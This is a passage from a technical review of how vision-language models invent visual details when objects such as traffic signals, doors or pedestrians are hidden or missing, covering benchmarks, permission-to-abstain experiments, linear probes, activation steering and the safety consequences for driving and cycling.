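The researchers propose that mirages arise in two ways. A model may answer from regularities in the text and ignore the image, or it may form an internal representation of visual content that isn't there. To measure the first tendency, they compare the log probability of the correct answer a* given the question Q with its log probability under an empty prompt, Q∅:

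PHI(Q) = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q∅)

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on the university-level questions and 0.30 on a set of expert medical questions. It was −0.41 on radiology questions, so their wording made the correct answer less likely. But mirage-like replies were also common on the radiology questions, and 98% of them were answers to questions that GPT-5-mini judged impossible to answer without the image. The researchers infer that text alone can't explain these replies.

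*Mirage Probes* proposes the two mechanisms as a hypothesis based on correlations. If it is right, a model that names the colour of a covered traffic signal is probably inventing visual content, because "What colour is the light?" contains few clues and the model's expectation comes from the visible street. Removing clues from the wording of test questions would then do little to reduce the error.

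### When an expected part is missing

With the bus in the way, the model still has most of the image and a real signal to look at. In the nearest test of this kind, *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of familiar things to remove a part that viewers would expect to see, such as an aeroplane's horizontal stabiliser. They made most of the edits with Nano Banana 2, Google's image-editing model, and the rest by hand, and people checked all of the results. The test has 118 images, and for each one a model had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

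| MissingBench-Verified (%) | Correct, original image | Correct, part removed | "Clearly visible", part removed | Correct after detector result, part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9 | 75.4 | 22.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.6 | 70.3 | 27.1 | 66.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 58.5 | 24.6 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 57.6 | 25.4 | 64.4 |
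| GLM 4.6V | 94.1 | 52.5 | 46.6 | 56.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9 | 49.2 | 26.3 | 52.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1 | 48.3 | 29.7 | 73.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 48.3 |

All ten models were at least 93% correct on the original images, where both "clearly visible" and "hard to see" counted as correct. On the edited images, they were between 44.1% and 75.4% correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on the originals and the worst on the edited images, so it leaned towards reporting parts as present. But most of its wrong answers were "hard to see", and it answered "clearly visible" less often than any other model. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher on the edited images but called the missing part clearly visible in more than half of them, which is a worse error for someone relying on the answer.

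In one of several attempts to correct the models, the researchers gave them a simulated result from an object detector, a program that searches an image for a named thing. The result was always that the detector had not found the part. When the models received this result before answering, scores on the edited images ranged from 57.6% to 72.9%. When they answered first, then received the result and answered again, Qwen 3.5 Plus improved from 48.3% to 73.7%, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 ended above 75%.

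Guo and colleagues see this as resistance to external evidence. But a model had no way of knowing that the detector was perfect, and real detectors are far from perfect. OWLv2, one of the two they tested, correctly found nothing in 83.8% of the edited images at its default setting, but it also missed the part in 52.6% of the originals. A "not detected" result from OWLv2 would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely when the part was gone as when it was there. By Bayes' rule, such a result should only slightly weaken a well-founded expectation that the part is there, so discounting it can be reasonable. Discounting it is a mistake, however, when the image itself shows that the part is missing.

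Giving three models tools to crop the image and adjust its contrast made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash went from 70.3% to 75.2% and Qwen 3.5 Flash from 47.5% to 51.7%, while Qwen 3.5 Plus stayed at about 48%. A model that two of the same researchers had previously fine-tuned on easier images of objects with missing parts scored 42.5%.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 either. It scored 65.3% with no reasoning, 66.1% at low effort, 60.2% at medium and 57.6% at the two highest settings. The largest difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). The researchers argue that this supports their view that the error is deeply embedded, but 118 images are too few to show that reasoning has no effect. With so few images, two scores near 60% would have to differ by about 12 points to be statistically significant, so a moderate benefit or harm could easily go unnoticed.

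The researchers picked the images by hand and describe the test as adversarial, so the percentages don't estimate how often models make such errors on ordinary photographs. They suggest that essential parts are especially hard for models to report as missing because the expectation of seeing them is so strong. As evidence, they cite an older hallucination test that involves weaker associations, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.8% and Qwen 3.5 Flash 75.6%. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

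The most important difference from an occlusion trap is that these parts are missing from places that are in view. An aeroplane tail with no visible stabiliser is strong evidence that there isn't one, so a model that reports one has either let its expectation override the image or misread the image. With the covered signal, nothing visible contradicts the expected answer. That could make a model even more likely to give that answer, or seeing a bus in front of the lamps could make it more cautious than an unexplained gap does. MissingBench-Verified can't show which of these happens. Its questions are also about whether a part is present, whereas the lamps behind the bus certainly exist and only their colour is in doubt.

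Some of the replies are still directly relevant to occlusion. Models sometimes explained a missing part by claiming that something hid it or that it was outside the frame. One model used the cropping tool correctly and got an image that clearly showed the stabiliser was missing, but then attributed its absence to the crop. A reply that mentions occlusion therefore does not prove that the model has found an occluder. In other cases, models described attributes of parts that were not visible at all, which is the behaviour most similar to naming the colour of a covered lamp.

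## Why the guess is reported as something seen

A model that answers "The light is green" when a bus is hiding the lamps may have failed to detect that they are hidden, or it may have detected this and named the expected colour anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the first failure calls for better perception and the second for different training or instructions.

### Matched videos with and without the evidence

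TRAPSBench is the most thorough attempt to tell these cases apart. Pramono and colleagues used a physics simulator to build 1,404 matched pairs, each with one item that a model can answer from the video and one that it can't. In 202 pairs, an opaque wall hides the outcome of an event, such as a collision. In another 500, the video stops before the end of an event too sensitive to small differences to predict, such as a tumbling die. In the remaining 702, the video is left intact and the question is replaced with one that has no answer, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

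The researchers tested 16 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3-VL, Gemma and LLaVA families. In the standard instructions, they told each model that it was part of a robot, that its output would guide the robot's movements in real time, and that it should analyse the scene briefly and give a final answer. The instructions didn't mention abstaining. Three models then voted on whether each reply was an abstention, without seeing the videos. One of these judges, Qwen3-VL Instruct, was also one of the models tested. A reply that expressed doubt but still committed to an outcome counted as an answer, not an abstention.

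Under the standard instructions, the 16 models abstained on between 0.2% (GPT-5 Mini) and 44.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the videos with a hidden outcome. Twelve of them abstained on less than 20%.

An earlier round of the same test gave a range of 0.3% to 23.7%. Pramono and colleagues then checked all 226 original occlusion pairs by hand and found duplicated clips and questions that didn't match the video. They discarded 24 pairs, corrected 22 and tested the models again. The paper therefore gives two figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget, 13.6% from the original round and 21.9% from the corrected one. The researchers don't attribute such changes to the corrections alone, because companies may have updated their models in the months between rounds and the test set-up also changed somewhat. The abstention rates below come from the corrected round, but the researchers did not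 repeat the steering experiments, the classification of invented answers or the breakdown by type of scene.

That breakdown suggests that a conspicuous occluder makes models abstain more often. Only three of the 15 original types of occlusion scene had what the researchers call an explicit visual occluder. On average, models abstained on 27.0% of the unanswerable videos of these three types and on 4.9% of those of the other 12. The description of the corrected set lists an occluder for every pair, so it isn't clear how prominent the occluders are in the other scenes. A bus in front of a signal is conspicuous, so the higher rate may be the better estimate for that case.

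How often models abstain also depends on the question. Abstention reached 41.4% when models had to say which of two balls came out of a tunnel first, but only 3.8% when they had to say yes or no to whether a hidden collision had happened. Pramono and colleagues suggest that guessing seems low-risk when there are few possible answers. If so, models would also be prone to guess the state of a traffic signal, which has few possible values. But models abstained 35.7% of the time when asked on which side a hidden ball had dropped, even though that question also had only two answers.

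### Invented observations

To see what the models said when they didn't abstain, the researchers took about 100 failures from each of six models and had Claude Opus 4.6 classify them. Between 87% and 99% contained at least one visual observation that the video didn't support. In one occlusion video, Gemini 2.5 Pro described an object entering from the right at 1.0 seconds, touching a wall at 3.2 seconds and rebounding, none of which was visible. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the replies without seeing Claude's labels, and Claude agreed with them 97% of the time on whether an observation was invented.

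A reply that names a hidden outcome is likely to claim something that the video doesn't show, so the choice of sample partly explains a high figure. Still, the models could have based their answers only on visible facts, such as the slope of a ramp, and few replies did. The models also rarely said that they couldn't tell before answering anyway. Claude found this in at most 9% of any model's failures, although it missed 8 of the 13 cases that human annotators found. The sample also covers unanswerable videos in general, so the percentages may differ for occlusion alone.

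### Permission to abstain

In a second condition, Pramono and colleagues added a sentence that both permitted and instructed the models to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing if the evidence was insufficient. This added sentence had a large effect on most models on the occlusion pairs.

| Occlusion pairs (%) | Correct abstention, standard | Correct abstention, with permission | False abstention, standard | False abstention, with permission |
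|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1 | 75.7 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.8 | 82.3 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 21.9 | 88.9 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 21.8 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.8 | 84.3 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 14.4 | 37.3 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.7 | 58.4 | 4.3 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 10.7 | 82.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
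| GPT-5, no reasoning | 3.8 | 69.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.3 | 74.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.2 | 45.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

When permitted to abstain, GPT-5 with high reasoning went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on about three quarters of the hidden outcomes, but on only 2% of the visible ones. A general increase in abstention would have affected both. Gemma's results look much more like that, since it also declined more than a third of the questions it could have answered. LLaVA hardly distinguished hidden outcomes from visible ones, with or without permission to abstain.

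Even the models that gained most gave some odd responses. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed to abstain, it declined to say how a die had landed in a video that showed the result, because a second die had covered the first. In the matching video, which ended before the die settled, it confidently answered "Blue."

Models behave similarly on real photographs. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, had a model write questions about unedited photographs and removed those whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. When they put the remaining questions to 11 models, the eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable ones and the three closed models on 16.3%. When they instead asked whether each question could be answered from the image, the open models identified an average of 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%. But the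 models also wrongly rejected 22.8% and 31.6% of the answerable questions, respectively, so part of the rise came from saying no more often overall.

These comparisons show that many models can recognise missing evidence when a prompt raises the possibility, but the prompt might have made them check for something they would otherwise have ignored. To find out whether the models also recognise missing evidence when answering the plain question, researchers have to look at the network's activity as it processes that question.

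### Reading the signal with a probe

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. Linear probes, which *Mirage Probes* also used, try to read a fact from these vectors. Pramono and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on both members of every pair and recorded its hidden states at 37 depths. They labelled each one "answerable" or "unanswerable" and fitted a formula of the form

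P(unanswerable | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state. Training the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that unanswerable items get high probabilities and answerable ones get low probabilities. The VLM itself doesn't change.

The researchers trained each probe on one kind of pair and tested it on another, for instance by training it on hidden outcomes and testing it on videos that stop too early. Testing a probe only on the kind of pair it was trained on would have proved little. Such probes separated the two groups perfectly from the first layer onwards, but a video with a wall across it looks different from one without, so they could have been detecting only the wall.

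They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen unanswerable item from the test set a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best result for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.91, means that the probe would rank about 91 out of 100 such pairs correctly. The percentage of videos it would classify correctly may be different, because that also depends on the cut-off between "answerable" and "unanswerable", and a cut-off chosen on one kind of video may work badly on another.

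| Probe trained on → tested on (AUROC) | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcomes → videos that stop early | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Videos that stop early → hidden outcomes | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Hidden outcomes → questions with a false premise | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Questions with a false premise → hidden outcomes | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The 0.91 comes from a probe trained on hidden outcomes and tested on questions with a false premise, such as one about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear in the video. The answerable and unanswerable items in that test use the same videos, so a probe that only detected the wall couldn't tell them apart. The probe must have picked up something that hidden outcomes and false premises have in common.

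The signal was also present when the model gave a confident wrong reply. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the unanswerable items that the model had answered anyway, and their answerable partners. The best result fell from 0.91 to 0.87, and most of the others changed little. If the probe had only detected that the model was about to say "I can't tell", it would have had nothing to detect in these cases.

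These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test labels to pick the best of 37 layers for each combination. The videos and questions within each set are also quite alike, so their hidden states may form tight clusters that an irrelevant difference could separate by luck at some layer. The same procedure gave only 0.57 for one combination in Qwen and 0.52 for one in LLaVA, so it does not find a clear signal in every combination.

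### Changing the signal by steering

A probe can find information in a network that has no effect on what the network writes. Activation steering tests for an effect by changing the hidden states while the model is generating its reply. Pramono and colleagues averaged the hidden states for unanswerable and for answerable items at layer 20 of Qwen3-VL-8B, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

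v = (m_unanswerable − m_answerable) / ‖m_unanswerable − m_answerable‖

This gives a direction v in the space of hidden states. During generation, they added αv to every hidden state at that layer, where α sets the size of the addition. If the direction affects abstention, adding it should make the model decline questions it can answer, and subtracting it should make the model try to answer questions it can't.

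When the prompt allowed abstention, adding the direction at the highest strength raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54%, on average over eight combinations of source and target. Subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32%. The direction taken from hidden outcomes had an especially large effect on the videos of dice and other unpredictable events. Adding it raised false abstention there from 18% to 90%, and subtracting it reduced correct abstention from 76% to zero.

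The results count against the idea that a strong enough push in any direction would disrupt the model and make it say "I don't know". The direction taken from the videos that stop early was effective on that kind of video, but it raised abstention on visible outcomes in the occlusion set only from 0% to 2%. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports similar evidence from text-only models, which abstained when pushed along such a direction.

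Under the standard prompt, which doesn't give permission to abstain, adding the direction to Qwen3-VL-8B raised abstention on answerable items only from 0% to 1%, while subtracting it still reduced abstention on unanswerable items from 10% to 4%. Pramono and colleagues infer that this prompt acts as a one-way gate, letting the model move towards answering but not towards abstaining. The gate was only partial in Gemma, where adding the direction under the same prompt raised abstention on answerable items from 3% to 17%, and absent in LLaVA, where abstention rose from 13% to 50%.

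Unlike the probes, steering therefore provides evidence that the direction can cause abstention. But the researchers point out that the direction might represent a general habit of hedging rather than missing evidence. They also note that their experiment does not establish whether the model's ordinary abstentions arise in the same way.

### Expression or perception

Pramono and colleagues conclude from the effect of permission, the probes and the steering that the bottleneck is "expressive, not perceptual", meaning that the models register missing evidence but their answers don't reflect it. He and Chen reach a similar conclusion from photographs. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, they found the direction that separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model had to judge answerability. The same direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.90 when the model was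 simply answering.

Some behavioural evidence supports this. In Zhang and colleagues' rendered rooms, models did well when asked whether an object was visible. But when less than 5% of it was in view, they often still gave its position or size, even though "Cannot determine" was among the options. GPT-5-mini chose that option 8.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 21.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 51.4% and GPT-4o 63.6%. So models that can tell an object is out of view may not use that information when asked about its other properties.

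The conclusion fits less well with the O-Bench results, where many models classified partly covered objects as uncovered. The question was directly about whether the object was covered, so a failure to abstain can't explain the wrong answers. Those models either didn't detect the overlap or didn't use it. However, the tests differ in difficulty. O-Bench uses everyday photographs in which the occluder may cover only a small part of the object, while the TRAPSBench scenes contain a few simple shapes.

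TRAPSBench's own results are also consistent with a fault in perception. When allowed to abstain, models did so on only 34.9% of the unanswerable videos without an explicit occluder, compared with 67.9% of those with one. If they had noticed the missing information in every video and only needed permission to say so, the difference should have been much smaller.

Models also declined faulty questions far more often than questions about unpredictable videos. Under the standard instructions, Qwen3-VL Instruct abstained on 82.3% of the questions with a false premise and on 12.9% of the corresponding videos that stopped early (both figures are from the original round). Evidently it could decline without permission when the problem was in the wording, whereas a general block on expressing doubt would have affected both. Pramono and colleagues' explanation is that a model can detect an absurd question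 from language alone, but for a video it has to judge whether the visual evidence is sufficient. If models make that judgement poorly, the problem isn't only in how they express doubt.

Qwen3-VL-8B, the model at the centre of the internal analysis, also behaved inconsistently across experiments. In the corrected round, it abstained on 10.9% of hidden outcomes with or without permission. In the steering experiments, which used the original pairs, it abstained on 46% of such videos when it had permission and no steering. The corrected round also ran the model at a different numerical precision and with fewer frames. If such details determine whether the gate opens, it may not be a stable property of the model.

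Answerability signals learned on one set of questions don't always carry over to another. He and Chen trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide whether to answer, partly on the basis of its hidden states. The model's answerability scores had an AUROC of 0.93 on new questions from their own set, but only 0.57 and 0.58 on two other collections of unanswerable questions. Their own set may also have been unusually favourable, because they kept an unanswerable question only if a Qwen model also classified it as unanswerable. This could make the distinction easier to find inside another Qwen model.

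*Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (Kim, Song and Lim, 2026) found almost no trace of the signal. The study tested InstructBLIP, an older VLM, on 10,000 pairs of images and questions, half of them unanswerable. It tried the model's confidence, the match between image and question, several probes and various combinations, and almost all the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.54. This result is hard to compare with TRAPSBench because the images and questions were more varied, less than a quarter of the unanswerable questions were unanswerable because the image lacked the needed information, and some were merely hard to understand. The probes also read the network that connects the image encoder to the language model and a representation of the question, so they could have missed a signal that forms later.

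Kim and colleagues masked the part of each image that was relevant to the question and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer fell. It fell by an average of 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.026 when they masked a random area of the same size. The model was clearly using the relevant part of the image, but the size of the fall predicted whether the question was answerable no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). In the bus case, a model that answers "green" might rely heavily on the visible street and the rim of the signal's housing. Masking them would lower its confidence, even though they don't show which lamp is lit.

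Even when a model has an internal signal, it may indicate only that something is wrong, not what. He and Chen tested a method in which a probe decides whether a question is unanswerable and, if so, makes the 3-billion-parameter model begin its reply with an apology and the word "because", then finish the sentence. This method chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.3% of the time. But only 26.0% of its replies also gave the correct answer or correctly explained what was missing, compared with 30.0% for the unmodified model. So the probe could detect that a question was unanswerable, but the model often couldn't explain why. For a driver, "I can't tell" is much more useful with a reason, such as "because a bus covers the lamps".

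A model's stated reason for not answering can also have nothing to do with the image. In *VisionTrap* (2025), a test with several kinds of unanswerable visual question, Google's PaliGemma most often replied that it was a base model without the training to answer, which accounted for 245 of the 476 listed replies. If abstentions were simply counted, these replies would make the model look cautious.

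The evidence fits a mixture of the two faults better than either one alone. Large recent models seem to detect conspicuous gaps but often fail to report them, as GPT-5's jump from 1.3% to 74.4% suggests. When the object blocking the view is small or inconspicuous, there is still a serious possibility that models fail to detect it. Researchers have probed only open models of modest size in this way, using simulated scenes and ordinary photographs, so it is still unknown whether a large commercial model detects a bus in front of a traffic signal.

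### The effect of reasoning

In TRAPSBench, writing out a chain of reasoning before answering did not consistently make models more likely to abstain when the outcome was hidden, though it should give them a chance to notice that the evidence is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 44.1% of hidden outcomes with reasoning and 14.4% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 18.8% with a full reasoning budget and 21.9% with a low one. GPT-5 abstained on 3.8% with no reasoning, 2.0% with medium and 1.3% with high, although the separate GPT-5 Pro reached 10.7%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained on 9.9%, compared with 13.5% for the ordinary version. This lack of a clear benefit resembles the result for GPT-5.2 on missing parts in MissingBench-Verified.

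Under the standard instructions, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained less often than the ordinary one, 29% against 38%. When the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer, the reasoning version abstained more often, 74% against 66%. The figures in both cases are averages over all four sets of pairs. Reasoning therefore didn't make the model unable to recognise missing evidence, but whether it then abstained seems to have depended on whether the prompt allowed it to.

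The models' reasoning sometimes included doubts that their answers left out. Among the failures that Pramono and colleagues classified, 17–24% of the reasoning traces expressed uncertainty about the visual evidence. The rate was highest for Qwen3-VL, at 24%, and was 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers conclude that Qwen answers despite its uncertainty, while Gemini sometimes abstains because of it. But they sampled only replies in which the model had failed to abstain. This excludes every trace in which uncertainty led to abstention, so the percentages can't show how often either model's reasoning expressed uncertainty overall.

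Their examples are also ambiguous. One video ends while a ball is heading for a seesaw, and the question is whether the ball ends up in the left bin, the right bin or somewhere else. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the ball wasn't visible and its path couldn't be determined. Without reasoning, it described the ball rolling into the blue bin. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL invented a roll to the left, while the ordinary version answered that the ball would enter neither bin. The researchers present that last answer as appropriate hesitation, but it looks more like another guess, because "somewhere else" was one of the options. If the judges counted many such answers as abstentions, the ordinary version's advantage on these videos comes partly from the scoring.

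### Training that rewards committed answers

A model may register that information is missing and still answer because of how it was trained. Pramono and colleagues suggest that training may reward fluent, committed reasoning without penalising speculation. He and Chen likewise suppose that the usual methods of teaching models to follow instructions and match human preferences reinforce substantive replies, so the model tends to answer regardless of what its hidden states contain.

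Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose that training gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a signal is green 55% of the time, abstaining is better than guessing green only when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.2 points. And if the score depends only on the colour, the model gains nothing by adding "probably" or explaining that a bus is in the way. The same rewards could therefore encourage the model both to guess and to report the guess as a plain observation.

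Models might also report guesses as observations because they follow the question strictly. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* reports that newer and larger models cope better with ambiguous images than earlier ones, but often hallucinate because they follow instructions to the letter. When asked "What colour is the light?", such a model may name a colour instead of saying that it can't see the light.

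Both explanations remain unproven. Different rewards could explain the differences between the Gemini and Qwen models, but the models also differ in their data, size and design. He and Chen showed that extra training on unanswerable questions can make a model abstain much more appropriately on similar questions. Training can therefore change the behaviour, but this doesn't show that rewards for committed answers caused it. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, with and without a penalty for unsupported answers, and compare how often each version named the colour of a light it couldn't see.

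## Signals, doors and pedestrians hidden by vehicles and crowds

The harm caused by an invented state and the amount of indirect evidence a model could have used instead both depend on the object. The third column below is partly guesswork, because few tests measure which state models default to for each object.

| Hidden object | State-bearing part | State a model may expect | Indirect evidence | Harm from a wrong guess |
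|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal | The lit lamp | Green, though the evidence conflicts | A second signal for the same lane, cross traffic, people on the crossing | Entering the junction or crossing on red |
| Parked car's door | The free edge | Shut | Someone in the driver's seat, a car that has just stopped | A cyclist hits the door or swerves into traffic |
| Bus, train or lift door | The edges of the door panels | Open at a stop, shut elsewhere | Passengers filing through, warning lights, a school bus's stop arm | Hitting someone who is getting off, or walking into a closing door or a gap |
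| Pedestrian, wholly hidden | The whole body | Nobody there | Feet under the vehicle, a shadow, another driver braking, a school nearby | A collision without time to brake |
| Pedestrian, partly hidden | Feet, legs and hips | Staying on the pavement | Head direction, a pushchair or dog in front | A collision, or braking for someone who is walking away |

### Traffic signals

When a bus hides a traffic light, the best evidence of its colour is a second signal facing the same lane, which normally shows the same colour. Other road users' movements also help, because they mostly obey signals. Cross traffic can be nearly as good as a second signal, as in the worked example with Bayes' rule. Brake lights ahead are weaker evidence of red, because drivers also brake when the junction is full. If a car ahead pulls away, the light is probably green at that moment, but it may change before the next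 car reaches the line.

A hidden traffic light may become visible a moment later. *V3LMA* (2025), which describes a driving system that combines video with written descriptions of detected objects, includes an example in which the car in front hides a traffic light in one frame but not in later ones. A model that receives a single still image doesn't have those later frames.

The closest evidence on what colour models expect a hidden light to be comes from lights that are visible but hard to see. In an example from *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026), the nearest set of traffic lights was small, distant and red. The base model answered "Green", as did a version trained to reason about the scene step by step, while a third model that concentrated on the lights answered correctly. *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) gives an example of a distant signal at night that a model wrongly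 called green, and describes the pattern as common on its night-time signal questions. Such examples can't establish a bias towards green without a comparison with how often models call green lights red.

In *DriveAction* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4.1 generally chose to stop and wait at traffic lights when it lacked the usual visual and language information. The findings are compatible, because a model could rate green as more likely and still stop as a precaution. A model's apparent expectation may therefore depend on whether it is asked about the light's colour or about what to do.

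Models also misread traffic lights in plain view. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) introduced DTPQA, a set of simple questions about traffic scenes that records the distance to the relevant object. Its traffic-light questions use driving-simulator images with lights 10 to 50 m away and almost equal numbers of each of the three colours. Nine VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a car's own computer, named the right colour 73–82% of the time. The much larger InternVL3-78B scored 84% and people scored 94%. The researchers chose the small models in March 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

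Partly covered road signs are easier to identify than signals because their messages don't change. Part of a stop sign's octagon can be enough to identify it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test in which VLMs identify 30 British signs with between 100% and 10% of the sign visible. An opaque rectangle stands in for the vehicle, tree or pedestrian that would cover the rest.

If a model wrongly reports a green light, a car could drive into cross traffic or a blind pedestrian could step into the road. Wrongly reporting a red light usually causes only a needless stop, although braking hard for it could cause a rear-end collision.

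### Doors

A car's front door normally opens from its rear edge, so a cyclist approaching from behind would see that edge move first, unless a van parked behind the car blocked the view. Parked cars' doors are nearly always shut, so a model that has learned this will rarely be wrong. If one parked car in 1,000 opened a door as a cyclist passed (an invented figure), a model that always answered "shut" would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss every opening door.

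Seeing that a door is shut isn't enough for the cyclist, because it can open a second later. More useful evidence would be a head in the driver's seat, brake lights that have just gone off, or a taxi stopped outside a station. A model could mention these without stating whether the door will open.

*From Steering to Pedalling* (Nakka and Nakka, 2026) tests VLMs on images from a cyclist's point of view. Its benchmark, CyclingVQA, has 2,009 multiple-choice questions about 695 images from Munich. Most of the questions are about signs and lanes, and none are about doors. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 81.8% over the eight tasks and GPT-5.1 averaged 77.6%, while guessing would average 34.3%. Several models specialised for driving did worse than strong general ones, so training on the view from a car doesn't necessarily help a model interpret a cyclist's view.

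One of the eight tasks is relevant to doors because it asks the model to put two nearby frames in order, which a model would also have to do to tell an opening door from a closing one. Gemini scored 55.0% on this task and GPT-5.1 scored 58.6%, not far above the 51.4% for guessing. At least six open models scored exactly 51.4%, perhaps because they gave the same answer every time. The frames show traffic scenes, not moving doors, and frames of a swinging door may be easier to put in order.

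Models can struggle to tell whether an object is open or closed even when nothing blocks the view. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai and Kurita, 2025) used pairs of images that differ in an object's state. A model had to identify the state, pick the image that matched a description, and say what had changed. Most open-weight models did no better than chance when these tasks were scored together. *Robotic State Recognition with Image-to-Text Retrieval Task of Pre-Trained Vision-Language Model* (2024) reported better results on a simpler task, judging whether four types of door were open or closed. Accuracy was 91–96% with optimised prompts, but only 69% and 74% with two baseline choices of prompt. A wrong answer about a half-hidden door could therefore come from the wording of the prompt as well as from the occlusion.

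A bus's doors are on the kerb side, so a driver overtaking a stopped bus can't see whether they are open or who is getting off. American school buses make up for this with a stop arm on the driver's side and a crossing arm at the front. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated an incident in which a driverless Waymo car drove round a school bus with both arms extended while students were getting off on the far side. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that investigators are now examining whether Waymo's 2025 software recall was effective. These investigations concern Waymo's automated driving system, so they aren't evidence about VLMs, but they do show that even indirect evidence provided on purpose, like these arms, doesn't guarantee the right response.

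Crowds often block the view of train and lift doors. Sliding doors are rigid, so a strip of doorway visible above people's heads usually shows how far they have opened. Refusing to answer because the crowd covers the lower half is therefore a false abstention. The crowd does hide the floor, including any gap at the platform edge. People filing through are good evidence that a doorway is open, but a lift's floor display shows only where the lift is, not whether its doors are open. Wrongly reporting a door as open is most dangerous for a blind passenger, who might walk into a closing door or step towards the space between two carriages.

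### Pedestrians

If a van completely hides a person, a model asked whether anyone is there may answer "No" only because it sees nobody. The listener will probably take this to mean that the road is clear. The model could avoid this confusion by answering, "I can't see anyone, but the van hides part of the kerb."

DTPQA suggests that models usually default to "nobody". When the small models failed to detect distant people, they answered "No" or "Zero", which took their accuracy below chance. When there was nobody in the scene, they were almost always right. Theodoridis and colleagues see this second result as positive because it suggests a low rate of hallucination. But the same habit would produce a confident and wrong "No" about a person behind a van. The test varied distance, not occlusion, and it didn't offer "can't tell" as an answer.

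A model's default answer can also change with the wording of the question. InternVL2.5-2B-MPO wrongly reported people in 4.5% of the real images labelled as empty, but in 47.5% of them when the question became "Do you see any humans present in the image?" Qwen2.5-VL-3B almost always answered "No" when asked whether any pedestrians were crossing the road, yet it was the best of the small models at counting them. It must have detected some of the pedestrians it failed to report, so poor perception can't fully explain its wrong answers.

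When a very large occluder blocks the view, a model may be cautious about the scene as a whole but still report that specific objects are absent. In one example from *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026), a black region covers the middle of a street photograph. The model answered "UNCERTAIN" for its driving decision because much of the scene was hidden, but its list of objects marked cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles as absent. The list's true-or-false format may have left no way to mark an object as unknown.

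The main question about a partly hidden pedestrian is usually which way they are moving. The feet, legs and hips are the best guide, but parked cars tend to hide them. The models tested in DTPQA couldn't judge direction even with the whole body in view. When asked whether a person in a real street was walking left or right, all ten models, including InternVL3-78B, scored between 48% and 52%. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 92%. The models did no better at 5 m, so distance wasn't the main problem. There would be little reason to trust one of these models if it said that a half-hidden pedestrian was walking away from the road.

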